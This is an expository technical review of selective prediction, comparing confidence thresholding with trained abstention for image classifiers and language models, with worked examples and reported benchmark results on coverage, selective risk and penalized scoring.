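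Some newer work connects the two by counting simulator uncertainty only where it affects value. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, train many dynamics models and estimate the value of the next state each one predicts. Their method, PhyB, keeps the $k$ lowest estimates $q_i$ and averages them with weights proportional to $e^{-q_i/\lambda}$. Suppose the estimates from four models are 4, 6, 9 and 10, with $k=2$ and $\lambda=2$. The weights on 4 and 6 are 0.73 and 0.27, so PhyB uses 4.5, while the plain average is 7.25. If the models predicted four different next states that were all worth 6, PhyB would use 6, with no penalty for the disagreement. MOPO's reward penalty cannot distinguish disagreement that affects value from disagreement that does not.

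Lin and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on D4RL and on tasks with random outcomes, using fixed settings. Their guarantee of pessimism holds only if the ensemble very probably contains a model with the true dynamics. PhyB also gets all its pessimism from differences between the models' predictions. If the models all predicted the same edge-of-reach state, PhyB would use whatever value the Q-network gave that state.

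## Should a classifier learn to reject inputs, or should its confidence be thresholded?

Thresholding a classifier's confidence is the better default. Training a network to reject inputs can make it a slightly better classifier, but its ordinary class probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones at least as well as its rejection output does. Neither method is dependable on inputs unlike the training data, where the answers a classifier withholds can be at least as accurate as the ones it gives.

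### When an answer is worth the risk

Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on automatic character recognition in the 1950s, is to answer whenever answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns nothing. If the classifier's best guess is right with probability $p$, answering earns an average of

$$p-4(1-p)=5p-4 ,$$

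which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.8. If a wrong answer cost 19 points, the threshold would be 0.95.

The classifier should abstain when $p$ is low, whatever the reason. If its best guess is right only 60 percent of the time, it should abstain whether the input is a blurred photograph or an unfamiliar animal. But the rule depends on the true probability, and a classifier has only an estimate. If its confidence is 0.9 on inputs where it is right 70 percent of the time, it will answer them and lose half a point on average.

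### Thresholding the top probability

The last layer of a classification network produces a score $z_j$ for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} .$$

The simplest explicit method uses the largest $p_j$ as the confidence and abstains when it falls below a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, call this score the softmax response. They note that it is useful for selection as long as it ranks right answers above wrong ones, even if it isn't an accurate probability.

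The dropout method runs the network many times on the same image, randomly switching off some neurons each time, and uses the variation in the output as the uncertainty. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, it performed almost identically to the softmax response. On ImageNet at 60 percent coverage, the softmax response had an error rate of 10 percent, while the dropout method's was more than 20 percent.

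A risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk changes as the threshold moves. The first two columns below are points on the curve for Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 network, which misclassifies about 6.5 percent of images when it rejects none. The other two columns are calculated from them. The third gives the error rate among the images added since the row above, and the fourth gives the average payoff per image with the payoffs of +1, −4 and 0.

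| Coverage | Error among all answers | Error among added images | Payoff per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78.6% | 0.9% | | 0.75 |
| 84.7% | 1.5% | 9% | 0.78 |
| 89.7% | 2.6% | 22% | 0.78 |
| 93.2% | 3.8% | 34% | 0.75 |
| 96.0% | 4.9% | 40% | 0.73 |
| 97.8% | 5.7% | 50% | 0.70 |

At 96 percent coverage, the classifier mislabeled 40 percent of the last images added, although its overall error rate was only 4.9 percent. Under Chow's rule, it should stop adding images once the error rate among the newly added ones reaches 20 percent, which happens here between 85 and 90 percent coverage.

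With a perfect ranking, the network would accept all its correct answers before any wrong one. It would make no errors up to 93.5 percent coverage, and its error rate at 96 percent coverage would be 2.5 percent instead of 4.9. Researchers often summarize the curve by averaging the selective risk over all levels of coverage.

### What a guarantee requires

Geifman and El-Yaniv also showed how to choose a threshold that guarantees a maximum error rate. Their procedure takes labeled images the network has not trained on, counts the mistakes among those with confidence above a candidate threshold, and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose 1,000 accepted images contain no mistakes and the limit may fail with probability 0.001. The limit $b$ solves $(1-b)^{1000}=0.001$, which gives 0.7 percent. A binary search finds the threshold, with a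 small correction for the number of thresholds it tries. On ImageNet, an answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's top five. The procedure guaranteed an error rate of at most 2 percent with 99.9 percent probability while accepting nearly 60 percent of images.

Conformal prediction gives a related guarantee by producing a set of labels. Suppose a designer has 999 labeled images and records the probability the network gave to each image's true label. To get a 90 percent guarantee, the designer finds the 100th lowest of these probabilities, say 0.15. The set for a new image then contains every label whose probability is at least 0.15. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its true label's probability is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,000 images. The set misses the true label only if that rank is among the lowest 100, so it contains the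 true label at least 90 percent of the time.

A classifier can use these sets to abstain by answering only when the set contains a single label. But the guarantee applies to all inputs taken together, not to the answered ones separately. Out of 1,000 images, 700 might get a single label, and the 100 misses could all fall among those 700, for a selective risk of about 14 percent.

Both guarantees rely on the labeled examples and the new inputs coming from the same source. Conformal prediction formally requires exchangeability, which means the data were equally likely to arrive in any order. Off-distribution inputs violate this condition, so the guarantees don't hold where caution matters most. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a method can have a guarantee under arbitrary changes in its inputs only if it makes assumptions about the structure of the problem or is free to abstain.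 A method that relies on abstention may answer very few inputs.

### Why recalibration barely helps

A classifier that is right 90 percent of the time and reports 90 percent confidence on every input is perfectly calibrated but useless for selective prediction, because its confidence doesn't distinguish its mistakes from its correct answers. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, identify five possible sources of the gap between a real classifier and one that ranks every correct answer above every mistake: noisy labels, a classifier too weak for the task, a poor ranking, too few test examples, and practical problems such as incomplete training or a change in the inputs.

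The part of the accuracy gap that comes from noise can be large, and no method of rejection can remove it. Rabanser and Papernot tested a small language model on multiple-choice questions and found that the gap, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 1.8 percentage points for the easiest quarter of the questions and 31.6 for the noisiest quarter.

Standard recalibration adjusts the confidence values after training. If the adjustment preserves their order, the classifier accepts exactly the same inputs at any given coverage. Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, divides all the logits by the same number. With three or more classes, this can reverse the order of two inputs, but it rarely does. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling consistently improved the calibration of image classifiers on CIFAR-100 but barely changed the gap.

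Calibration still matters if the designer sets the threshold from the penalties for errors and rejections. Chow's rule puts the threshold at 0.8 in the example above, and an overconfident network will answer too many inputs at that setting. A designer with labeled data can avoid this by choosing the threshold from the measured risk-coverage curve.

Ensembles change how images rank by confidence, because averaging the probabilities of five networks lowers confidence where the networks disagree. This reduced the gap more than any other method Rabanser and Papernot tested on CIFAR-100. Self-adaptive training, the only method tested with built-in rejection, narrowed it slightly.

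They also trained a small network to predict a classifier's mistakes from its internal features. If this network predicts mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking could be improved. On CIFAR-100, the network improved on the softmax response but hardly at all on self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On a harder task, distinguishing 196 models of car, it improved on both the softmax response and self-adaptive training but added little to the ensemble.

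### Training a network to reject

The built-in route makes rejection part of training. *SelectiveNet* (2019) describes a network with one output $f(x)$ for the prediction and another, $g(x)$, between 0 and 1, for whether to answer. With a target coverage $c$, its training loss over $n$ examples is

$$\frac{\sum_i g(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)}+\lambda\,\max\Big(0,\;c-\frac1n\sum_i g(x_i)\Big)^2 ,$$

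where $\ell$ is the loss on a single prediction. The first term is the average loss on accepted examples, so the network can lower it by rejecting hard ones. The second term penalizes coverage below the target, without which the network could reject almost everything. After training, it answers when $g(x)$ is above 0.5. A third output, used only in training, makes predictions for every example. As *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) explains, it keeps the shared layers from overfitting to the examples the network accepts.

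Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, add an extra class that stands for abstaining and train the network as if it were betting on a horse race. The network divides its money among the classes and a reserve $r$. A bet on the true class pays $o$ times the stake, the other bets are lost, and the reserve is kept. If $b_y$ is the bet on the true class, the loss is

$$-\log(o\,b_y+r) .$$

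Suppose there are ten classes and $o=4$, and the network assigns probability $q$ to the top class and splits the rest equally among the other nine. The best strategy is to bet only on the top class and keep a reserve of $\tfrac43(1-q)$, up to a maximum of 1. The reserve is 0.13 for $q=0.9$ and 0.67 for $q=0.5$. It therefore ranks these inputs by confidence in the same order as the top probability does. If a network had learned this strategy, thresholding the reserve would amount to applying Chow's rule, and the extra output would add no information.

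### Where the gains come from

A learned rejection output could help because it detects mistakes, or because training with it produces a better classifier. To separate the two effects, one can train the network to reject, then ignore its rejection output and threshold its class probabilities instead.

The results for this comparison come from *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022). The table gives errors per 1,000 answers, averaged over all levels of coverage, on test images like those in training. The softmax rows use probabilities averaged over 50 dropout runs.

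| Training and score | Wildlife cameras | Animals and objects | Tumor slides | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, softmax | 52.6 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 67.0 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Deep Gamblers, rejection output | 101 | 11.0 | 4.1 | 89.8 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Deep Gamblers, softmax | 54.8 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 66.3 | 5.3 | 4.6 |

Replacing the rejection output with the softmax response lowered the error on five of the six datasets. Deep Gamblers training, scored by softmax, also beat ordinary training on four of the six, mostly by small margins. So the benefit came from a better classifier, and using the rejection output usually raised the error. The averaging gives the softmax results some advantage, but even a single run of an ordinarily trained network beat the rejection output on four datasets.

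For SelectiveNet, the differences are too small to settle the question. In one comparison from *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), with a target coverage of 90 percent, its rejection output gave an error rate of 11.4 percent. Thresholding the same network's softmax response gave 10.4 percent, and an ordinary network gave 10.3 percent, all with margins of about 1.4 points. At 85 percent coverage, the rejection output did slightly better than the softmax response, with 8.1 percent against 8.5. These results give little reason to use special training, which for SelectiveNet also fixes the target coverage in advance.

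### Cautious outputs on unfamiliar inputs

SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers learn when to reject from ordinary training examples, so nothing in their losses directly controls the rejection output elsewhere. Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, adds a second dataset of unrelated inputs and trains the network to give flat predictions on them. For each outlier, the loss includes a multiple of

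$$-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j ,$$

where $k$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, this is 2.3 if every class gets 10 percent and 6.1 if one class gets 99 percent and the others share the rest. It is built-in pessimism, like the term in CQL that lowers the values of unrecorded actions. The designer has to choose the outliers, and training on photographs of animals may not prepare a medical classifier for a faulty scanner.

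Networks can also become cautious without any outliers in training. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often drift toward a constant as inputs become less familiar. The constant is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class in the training data, so with ten equally common classes, each class's probability drifts toward 10 percent.

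They tested this on eight datasets of images and text. To measure how unfamiliar the new inputs were, they trained a simple model to tell them from the training inputs. The more easily it could do so, the closer the predictions generally were to the constant. Predictions also drifted toward the constant in networks that predict a number along with its standard deviation. The predicted standard deviation rose on unfamiliar inputs, so the drift isn't just all outputs shrinking toward zero.

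Kang and colleagues explain the drift in three steps.

1. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Training shapes the weights to respond strongly to a narrow range of patterns.
2. Unfamiliar inputs tend to fit those patterns poorly, so the signal weakens from layer to layer.
3. The biases don't depend on the input. When the signal is weak they dominate the output, and in trained networks the output they produce alone is close to the best constant guess.

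Measurements on several image networks fit this account, and Kang and colleagues prove parts of it for a simplified class of networks.

Because a network's predictions tend to drift toward the best constant guess on unfamiliar inputs, a designer can make it more cautious by choosing a loss for which that guess is to abstain. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward of each possible action, with +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$. As inputs become less familiar, the predicted rewards drift toward −3.5 for every class and stay at 0 for abstaining, so the network abstains more often without anyone having to set a threshold or estimate uncertainty.

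With these payoffs, a network that drifts toward the constant will abstain on unfamiliar scans only if every class makes up less than 80 percent of the training data, the same figure as the threshold in Chow's rule. If 90 percent of the training scans are healthy, always answering "healthy" earns $0.9-0.4=0.5$ on average, which beats abstaining, so the network will call unfamiliar scans healthy.

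On four image datasets, the reward-predicting networks earned more reward than ordinary classifiers, and the gap grew as the images became less familiar. But those classifiers had no way to abstain, so this comparison doesn't show that reward prediction beats thresholding. A third method did threshold a classifier's confidence, after calibrating it on the unfamiliar images themselves, and served as an upper limit on performance. Reward prediction came fairly close to that limit. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not the best available for selective classification.

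The drift also has exceptions. On handwritten digits altered to fool the network, the signal grew stronger and the predictions moved away from the constant. This weakness matters when something optimizes against the caution. The drift reversed even without an attacker in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Its predictions moved toward the constant when the images were blurred, but away from it when noise was added. The network predicted higher ages for noisier images, possibly because it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles.

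An older result seems to contradict the drift. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that networks built from ReLUs, the most common kind of artificial neuron, can make near-certain predictions far from the training data. These networks are made of linear pieces. An input that keeps growing in a fixed direction eventually stays within one piece, where the gaps between logits usually grow in proportion to the input's size. With two classes and a gap of 0.1 times the size, the top probability is 0.73 at size 10 and 0.99995 at size 100.

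The two findings mostly concern different inputs. The theorem covers inputs that grow without limit, such as an image with impossibly bright pixels. Kang and colleagues studied images of ordinary brightness with unfamiliar content, and their theory assumes a limit on input size. An input can be unfamiliar in either way, so the drift is a tendency on natural inputs, not a guarantee.

### When the inputs change

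The main test by Jaeger and colleagues used changed inputs. The table shows errors per 1,000 answers for networks trained on CIFAR-100, again averaged over all levels of coverage. In the last three columns, some images belong to none of the network's classes, so any answer to them is an error. ConfidNet, an explicit method, trains an additional network to estimate the probability of the true class.

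| Score | Familiar images | New varieties of known classes | Corrupted images | CIFAR-10 photos | House numbers | Other photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 70 | 230 | 289 | 312 | 533 | 321 |
| Largest logit | 88 | 233 | 312 | 318 | 544 | 270 |
| ConfidNet | 73 | 232 | 290 | 321 | 552 | 285 |
| Deep Gamblers, rejection output | 90 | 376 | 311 | 325 | 520 | 291 |

Errors rise steeply for every method. The rejection output does better than softmax on house numbers and on the other photos, but much worse on new varieties of known classes. Jaeger and colleagues found that no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across all their datasets and a realistic range of changes. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, 2022) similarly found no score that consistently beat softmax at detecting misclassified images.

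A method's advantage on familiar data may not hold on new data. On the tumor slides, Deep Gamblers' rejection output made 4 errors per 1,000 answers on familiar data, compared with 10 for a single run of an ordinary network's softmax response. On slides from a different hospital, it made 218, compared with 143 for the ordinary network, although results on this dataset varied a lot between runs.

Some earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax because of rounding. Computers usually store softmax probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds values very close to 1 to exactly 1. Jaeger and colleagues found that this happened to 82 percent of CIFAR-10 images in one highly accurate network, which made it impossible to rank those images by confidence. With 64 bits, the average error fell from 3.5 to 0.95 per 1,000 answers. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* identifies a related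 weakness, that softmax scores are sensitive to the scale of the logits, and proposes scores based on the margins between raw logits instead.

Newer work confirms that confidence becomes less useful as inputs change. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap to a perfect ranking widened as they corrupted images more heavily. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained networks on satellite and other images by withholding the least confident 10 percent of answers. The gain in accuracy shrank to zero as the changes became more severe. For the most overconfident networks, withholding these answers lowered accuracy because they were right more often than the rest.

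A model's confidence can also stay nearly the same when information is missing. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested Google's Gemini on questions about videos and found that its confidence changed only modestly when two thirds of the frames were removed.

One response is to measure unfamiliarity separately, for example by the distance between an input's internal features and those of the training data. In a stronger network that Jaeger and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, using distance alone instead of softmax lowered errors on CIFAR-10 photos from 238 to 219 per 1,000 answers, but raised them from 70 to 158 on new varieties of known classes. Many of those images look unfamiliar even though the network classifies them correctly. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* describes a 2025 method by Heng and Soh that combines distance with the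 logits and was more robust when the inputs changed.

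## Should a language model be trained to say "I don't know", or have its confidence measured?

Measuring confidence has worked better for factual questions, especially when a separately trained model judges whether each answer is right. Training the model itself to abstain has worked better on math problems when wrong answers are heavily penalized. Both methods often fail on questions unlike those used to train or calibrate them. Further training or one extra line in the prompt can also weaken learned abstention.

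### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose best guess has a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing never scores worse. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that learns to predict text will produce hallucinations (confident, plausible falsehoods) wherever it can't tell false statements from facts, and that later training fails to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing. They propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored, since adding separate tests for hallucination would leave the old incentive in place.

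A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, Chow's rule is to answer only if $p-\lambda(1-p)$ is positive, where $p$ is the chance of being right. That requires

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.91 for a penalty of 10. Another version of the rule sets the threshold $t$ directly and gives 1 point for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering scores $p$ on average, so it scores higher than abstaining when $p$ exceeds $t$.

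Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained three models by reinforcement learning, some with the ordinary reward and some with a penalty for errors. They scored the models on two sets of new questions, giving $1-t$ points for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, with $t$ at 0.6 and 0.8. The penalty raised the average score by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question, but five of the six penalty-trained results were still below zero, the score for always abstaining.

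### Measuring confidence from outside

One explicit uncertainty estimate, P(True), comes from asking the model to check its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues introduced it in 2022. The model sees the question and a proposed answer and must reply "True" or "False". Instead of taking the reply at face value, the designer reads the scores the model gives to the two words. If $z$ is the score for "True" minus the score for "False", then

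$$P(\text{True})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

This number is often too high. Terven and colleagues correct it by replacing $z$ with $az+b$, choosing $a$ and $b$ to fit a set of questions with known answers. For example, $z=2$ gives a raw value of 0.88, but with $a=0.5$ and $b=-0.5$ the corrected value is 0.62. As with most classifier recalibration, the ranking of answers stays the same as long as $a$ is positive.

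Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, measures disagreement instead. The model answers the same question several times, and a program groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$-\sum_k f_k\ln f_k ,$$

where $f_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If nine answers out of ten agree, the entropy is 0.33. If the ten answers split evenly into five groups, it is 1.61. The method catches details that the model invents afresh each time. It misses a falsehood that the model repeats consistently, such as a popular misconception, just as an ensemble misses errors that all its members share.

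The simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is. Models can learn to give useful probabilities in words, but Xiong and colleagues found that models without this training often give probabilities that are too high.

### Training the model to abstain

R-Tuning (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds in caution through ordinary supervised training. The designer has the model answer the training questions, then trains it to express uncertainty on the ones it got wrong. The hope is that the model learns to express uncertainty in general when it doesn't know an answer. R-Tuning also uses a trained model to score answers from a different model, which turns the learned caution into an explicit uncertainty estimate.

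*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), led by Katie Kang, offers a reason why this might work. Kang's earlier work found that a network's outputs drift toward the best constant guess on unfamiliar inputs. In a language model, the default response comes from the fine-tuning examples that were unfamiliar to the model. If those examples pair obscure questions with confident answers, the model learns to give similar confident answers whenever it doesn't know, but if the paired response is "I don't know", that becomes the default. A designer can therefore change how the model responds to unfamiliar questions by changing the responses in those examples.

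Reinforcement learning does not need a target response for each question. The model produces several responses, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. TruthRL, from Wei and colleagues (2026), gives separate rewards for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. These rewards closely resemble the rule above with a penalty of 1, under which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above one half.

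### Both routes on the same model

Terven and colleagues compared the two routes on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The model had to give short answers to trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset without looking anything up. The researchers used up to 2,000 questions for training and another 2,000 for testing. They also tested every method on 500 questions from a different dataset, NQ-Open, which they did not use for training or calibration.

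In the explicit route, the original model always gave its best answer, and a separate score determined whether that answer was released. One score was P(True), recalibrated on another 500 TriviaQA questions. The other came from a "learned selector", the same model with a small set of additional weights trained to judge answers. The selector was trained on 8,000 of the original model's answers, four for each training question, each labeled right or wrong. Its scores were then recalibrated the same way.

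For the built-in route, reinforcement learning trained the model to either answer or say "I don't know". Four variants differed in how many responses they compared at once, whether each question appeared with one threshold or several, and whether the reward depended on the threshold stated in the prompt. The table includes the highest- and lowest-scoring variants. All results are averages over two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, that the reinforcement learning had not used. Scores are in points per question, using the same scoring rule as before.

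| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open selective risk | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning, lowest | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −0.077 |
| Reinforcement learning, highest | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
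| P(True), raw | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −0.229 |
| P(True), recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | | 0 | 0% | | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than recalibrated P(True) and had a lower error rate. At a threshold of 0.65, both methods answered about 40 percent of the questions, but the selector got 16.2 percent of its answers wrong, compared with 23.0 percent for P(True). At the stricter threshold of 0.85, P(True) released only two of its 2,000 answers, while the selector released 21 percent and got 11.3 percent of those wrong.

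When one right and one wrong TriviaQA answer are picked at random, the selector gives the right one a higher score 85 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for P(True). The additional labels alone don't explain the gain. When Terven and colleagues refit P(True) on the same 8,000 labels, it did no better on this measure, because refitting only rescales a single number. The selector could use the labels to learn new signs of a wrong answer.

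Reinforcement learning made the model more cautious, but on TriviaQA all four variants scored lower than recalibrated P(True), which did not change the model's weights. On NQ-Open, the best variant scored slightly higher than recalibrated P(True) and the other three scored lower. The variants were hard to rank because the differences between them changed sign between training runs. For example, making the reward depend on the stated threshold raised the score in two runs and lowered it in the third.

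One difficulty comes from how this kind of training compares responses. It judges each response by its reward minus the average reward of the others in its group. If every response in the group is an answer, each reward is $c_i-t$, where $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The comparison is then

$$(c_i-t)-\overline{(c_j-t)}=c_i-\overline{c_j},$$

where the bar is the average over the other responses. The threshold cancels, so the model learns nothing about the cost of errors from that question. It can learn about it only when at least one response abstains. Terven and colleagues don't claim that this explains the uneven results.

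The selector trained on all 2,000 questions, while each reinforcement learning run used 504. Each of those runs still took about two hours, compared with under 40 minutes to train a selector, not counting the time to generate the answers it judged. So the experiment shows which method was more useful with limited training, and more training might help reinforcement learning more than it helps the selector.

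On NQ-Open, every method scored worse than always abstaining. Only 54 percent of the answers the selector released were right at a threshold of 0.65, and only 66 percent at 0.85. The selector still ranked NQ-Open answers better than P(True) did, so it failed mainly because its scores did not match the true chance of being right. On a smaller set of 200 NQ-Open questions with an easier threshold of 0.60, it just broke even.

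Part of the shortfall came from the grading, which required an exact match with a listed answer. A partial human review found 19 correct NQ-Open answers that the program had marked wrong. With those corrections, the selector's score rose to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether it was better or worse than always abstaining. Its advantage over P(True) on TriviaQA barely changed.

### When trained abstention wins

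In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) got better results from training models to abstain. Their method, reinforced hesitation, uses the reward of +1, 0 and $-\lambda$ and trains a separate model for each penalty. They mainly compared it with RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues (2026), using the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on hard competition problems from the MATH benchmark.

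RLCR is a hybrid of the two routes, which trains the model to state its confidence and then applies a threshold to it. The reward has one part for correctness and another for calibration. If the model states a confidence of $q$ in an answer that is right with probability $p$, the calibration part averages, up to a constant,

$$2pq-q^2 ,$$

which is highest at $q=p$. With $p=0.7$, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 and stating complete certainty earns 0.40, so honesty pays. The designer can then use one model at any penalty by setting the threshold to $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

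If the stated confidence were perfectly calibrated and the answers were the same, answering only when it exceeded a suitable threshold would give the same decisions as ideal training to abstain. The table shows the actual results as percentages of problems. The score is the percentage right minus $\lambda$ times the percentage wrong.

| Penalty | RLCR right / wrong / abstained | RLCR score | Trained abstention right / wrong / abstained | Trained abstention score |
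|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7 / 11.3 / 0.0 | 88.7 | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1 | 88.5 |
| 1 | 87.3 / 7.4 / 5.3 | 79.9 | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 | 81.3 |
| 2 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.2 | 69.3 | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 | 73.6 |
| 5 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.3 | 51.9 | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 | 55.8 |
| 10 | 42.7 / 2.6 / 54.7 | 16.7 | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4 | 34.9 |

The two methods perform equally well when errors carry no penalty, and trained abstention does better as the penalty rises. At a penalty of 10, the error rates are almost the same, but the model trained to abstain solves 20 percentage points more of the problems. RLCR's stated confidence was informative, but for many right answers it was just below the 0.91 threshold.

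Some of this gap comes from the choice of threshold. RLCR's results are nearly identical at penalties of 2 and 5, so it hardly ever stated a confidence between the thresholds for those penalties, 0.67 and 0.83. A designer who picked thresholds by measured results could have used 0.5 for a penalty of 2 and scored 72.5, close to the specialist's 73.6. For a penalty of 10, a threshold of 0.83 would have raised RLCR's score from 16.7 to 22.9, closing about a third of the gap. The remaining gap suggests that training with the actual penalty helps when the penalty is very high.

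The drawback is having to train a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model that read the penalty in its prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separate models. Training with a fixed penalty worked slightly better, probably because the single model mostly learned to act on the average penalty.

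Mohamadi and colleagues made use of several specialists by sending each problem to the most cautious one first and passing it to the next whenever a specialist abstained. This solved 90.0 percent of the problems with an average of 1.6 attempts, close to the 91.1 percent solved by taking the most common of 16 answers from the penalty-free model.

### Telling a model the scoring rule

A simpler method is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, at penalties up to 100. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty. The penalties had some effect on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5 to 21 percent.

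Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, examined whether a rise in abstention means that a model is following the confidence threshold it was given. The main test used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told each model to abstain if its chance of being right was below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

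Moon also checked each question separately. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 shouldn't answer it at 0.9, whatever its confidence. Without the added line, the models made such inconsistent choices on an average of 13.5 percent of questions, and one did so on 40 percent. Even when the prompt gave the probability that the answer was right, the models barely used the threshold, averaging 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (following it exactly).

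Larger models may do better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and Moon reports that these models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

Moon then used the same confidence estimate in both routes, so the comparison is unusually clean. The model was OLMo 3 7B, and the estimate was P(True), recalibrated on trivia questions. In the explicit version, a program outside the model released an answer only if the estimate exceeded a threshold. In the built-in version, Moon trained the model on examples that followed the same rule at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9.

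The external rule scored higher at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, but fell slightly below constant abstention at 0.9. Oddly, the trained model answered 31 percent of questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17 percent at the easier threshold of 0.3, which had not appeared in training. A later version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but its advantage over constant abstention still vanished at 0.75.

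The trained abstention also depended on the wording of the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered about 1 percent of questions, but it answered more than 93 percent when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words". Training at four thresholds did not fix this. The result comes from one model and one training recipe. The same training did better on Qwen2.5-7B, where it raised the score at 0.75 from below the score for always abstaining to above it.

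The external rule needs labeled questions for calibration. With the raw value of P(True), it scored far below constant abstention at a threshold of 0.75. Recalibrating on 100 questions brought its score close to zero, and 200 made it positive. It is safer to calibrate on questions that are harder than those expected in use. In the test on 12 models, a rule calibrated on TriviaQA did worse than constant abstention at 0.75 on PopQA, which includes questions about obscure subjects. When the rule was calibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, it erred toward caution instead.

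### Questions that have no answer

Some questions are unanswerable, such as a math problem that asks for $x^2+y$ but never defines $y$. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of its research, points out that accuracy can therefore never reach 100 percent, but that models can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining. To abstain on a question like this, a model has to notice the flaw in the question, which is different from doubting its own knowledge.

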